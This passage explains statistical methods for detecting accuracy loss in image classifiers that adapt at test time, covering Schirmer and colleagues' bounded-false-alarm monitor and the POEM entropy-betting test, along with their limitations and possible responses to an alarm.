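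The method requires several networks, or several adapted versions of one, along with labeled ordinary images. It works less well when agreement still fits a line poorly after adaptation. On iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs from camera traps, Kim, Sun and colleagues found that adaptation raised the R² of the agreement line from 0.16 to only 0.67, where 1 is a perfect fit. An operator can detect a poor fit without labels, but a good fit doesn't prove that accuracy follows the agreement line, since the theory above covers only accuracy.

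Even a temperature chosen using a perfect estimate of stream accuracy might leave some confidence levels too high and others too low.

### Alarms with a bounded rate of false positives

The average errors reported for the estimates so far were measured on benchmarks and may not hold on a new stream. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) observes that adaptation research has focused more on performing well after a critical change than on flagging it. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, designed an alarm for models that are being adapted, with a statistical limit on how often it goes off by mistake.

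The running error is the average error of the successive adapted models since the stream began. The alarm should go off if the running error exceeds the source model's error on ordinary data by more than a chosen tolerance, which is 5 points in most tests. The monitor computes a lower bound for the running error and an upper bound for the source error, and raises the alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance. With Schirmer and colleagues' settings, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 20%, however long the stream runs.

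To bound the error without labels, the monitor flags predictions whose confidence is below a threshold. For classification errors, the bound amounts to

error on the stream ≥ share flagged on the stream − share of source images flagged though correct.

If the monitor flags 45% of the stream and had flagged 5% of source images that were in fact correct, the error is at least 40%. This holds only if, on average over the stream,

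flagged but correct ≤ flagged but correct on source data + unflagged but wrong.

The model's confidence must separate right answers from wrong ones, but it doesn't have to be calibrated. Overconfidence leaves more wrong predictions unflagged, which doesn't violate this condition but loosens the bound and delays the alarm. If a shift makes the model underconfident in many correct predictions, the condition can fail, and then the limit on false alarms no longer holds. Checking the condition requires labels from the stream. The guarantee also assumes independent data, but consecutive video frames are not independent.

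Because adaptation changes the scale of the model's confidence, the monitor resets its threshold after every update, using 1,000 labeled source images. In tests with Tent, CoTTA, SAR and SHOT, it raised an alarm within 25 steps on ImageNet images with severe Gaussian noise. It correctly raised no alarm on ordinary ImageNet images or on satellite images from successive years, where error rose but stayed within the tolerance.

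Schirmer and colleagues then made Tent collapse by using a very high learning rate, and the monitor raised an alarm shortly afterward. It probably still worked because it chooses its threshold using labeled source images. A collapsed model misclassifies nearly all of them, so the best threshold flags nearly everything. The monitor might miss a model that fails on the stream but still classifies the source images well.

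With methods that adapt only the last layer, such as T3A, confidence varied too little between images and the alarm failed under severe shift. Measuring each image's distance from the nearest class prototype worked better. Delay is a more general problem, because the running error includes every earlier batch. If a model's error is 20% for 1,000 steps and then jumps to 60%, the running error takes another 143 steps to rise by 5 points, and allowing for statistical uncertainty delays the alarm further.

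The monitor can also track the Brier score, which makes it sensitive to calibration as well as to the separation of classes.

### Betting against unchanged entropy

*Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching* (Bar, Shaer and Romano, 2024) tests a different claim, that the entropies of the model's predictions have the same distribution as on source data. Its method, POEM, first records the source model's entropies on unlabeled source images. It then converts each new entropy into its rank u among them, scaled from 0 to 1. If the distribution hasn't changed, the ranks are spread evenly and average 0.5.

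POEM then places imaginary bets that something has changed. It starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it after each image by

1 + ε (u − 0.5),

where ε, between −2 and 2, is the size and direction of the bet. POEM sets it from past images only. If the ranks really are evenly spread, the bets are fair, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. If ε is 1 and every rank is 0.9, each image multiplies the stake by 1.4, and nine images take it past 20.

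The same bets guide adaptation. POEM gives each image a target rank

½ εu² + (1 − ε/2) u,

converts it back into an entropy, and takes a gradient step toward it. When entropies are too high, the target is lower, as with Tent. When they are too low, ε becomes negative and the target is higher, so POEM can reduce confidence where Tent would keep raising it.

On ordinary ImageNet images, POEM barely changed a Vision Transformer's ECE, while Tent, EATA, SAR and CoTTA tended to increase it. On ImageNet-C at severity 5, POEM reached 67.4% accuracy, compared with 64.1% for EATA and 51.7% without adaptation. Bar and colleagues focused on accuracy for the corrupted images, and matching entropies doesn't ensure calibration on them. If a source model was calibrated at 85% accuracy and the adapted model reaches only 67%, restoring the original confidence leaves the adapted model about 18 points overconfident.

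The guarantee covers false alarms about entropy, not accuracy. Bar and colleagues concede that label shift could trigger unnecessary adaptation, and Schirmer and colleagues object that a change in entropy may be harmless. Harm can also occur without an alarm, because POEM's updates push the entropies back toward their source distribution, so the stake grows more slowly whether or not the predictions are correct.

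### What an alarm can trigger

Bar and colleagues suggest using their test to decide when to reset the model and when to alert an operator, but did not evaluate either use. Schirmer and colleagues intend their alarm as a signal to take the model offline and retrain it. Resetting to the source model would be easy to add, but it helps only if adaptation caused the failure. If the new conditions are too severe, the source model will do no better.

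Neither study tested a handoff to a person. Both alarms apply to the whole stream, so they can't pick out the individual images that need review, which is what a confidence threshold is meant to do. After an alarm, a clinic could send every case to a doctor until someone had labeled a sample of recent images. With those labels, the clinic could measure accuracy and calibration directly and check whether the condition behind Schirmer and colleagues' guarantee had held.
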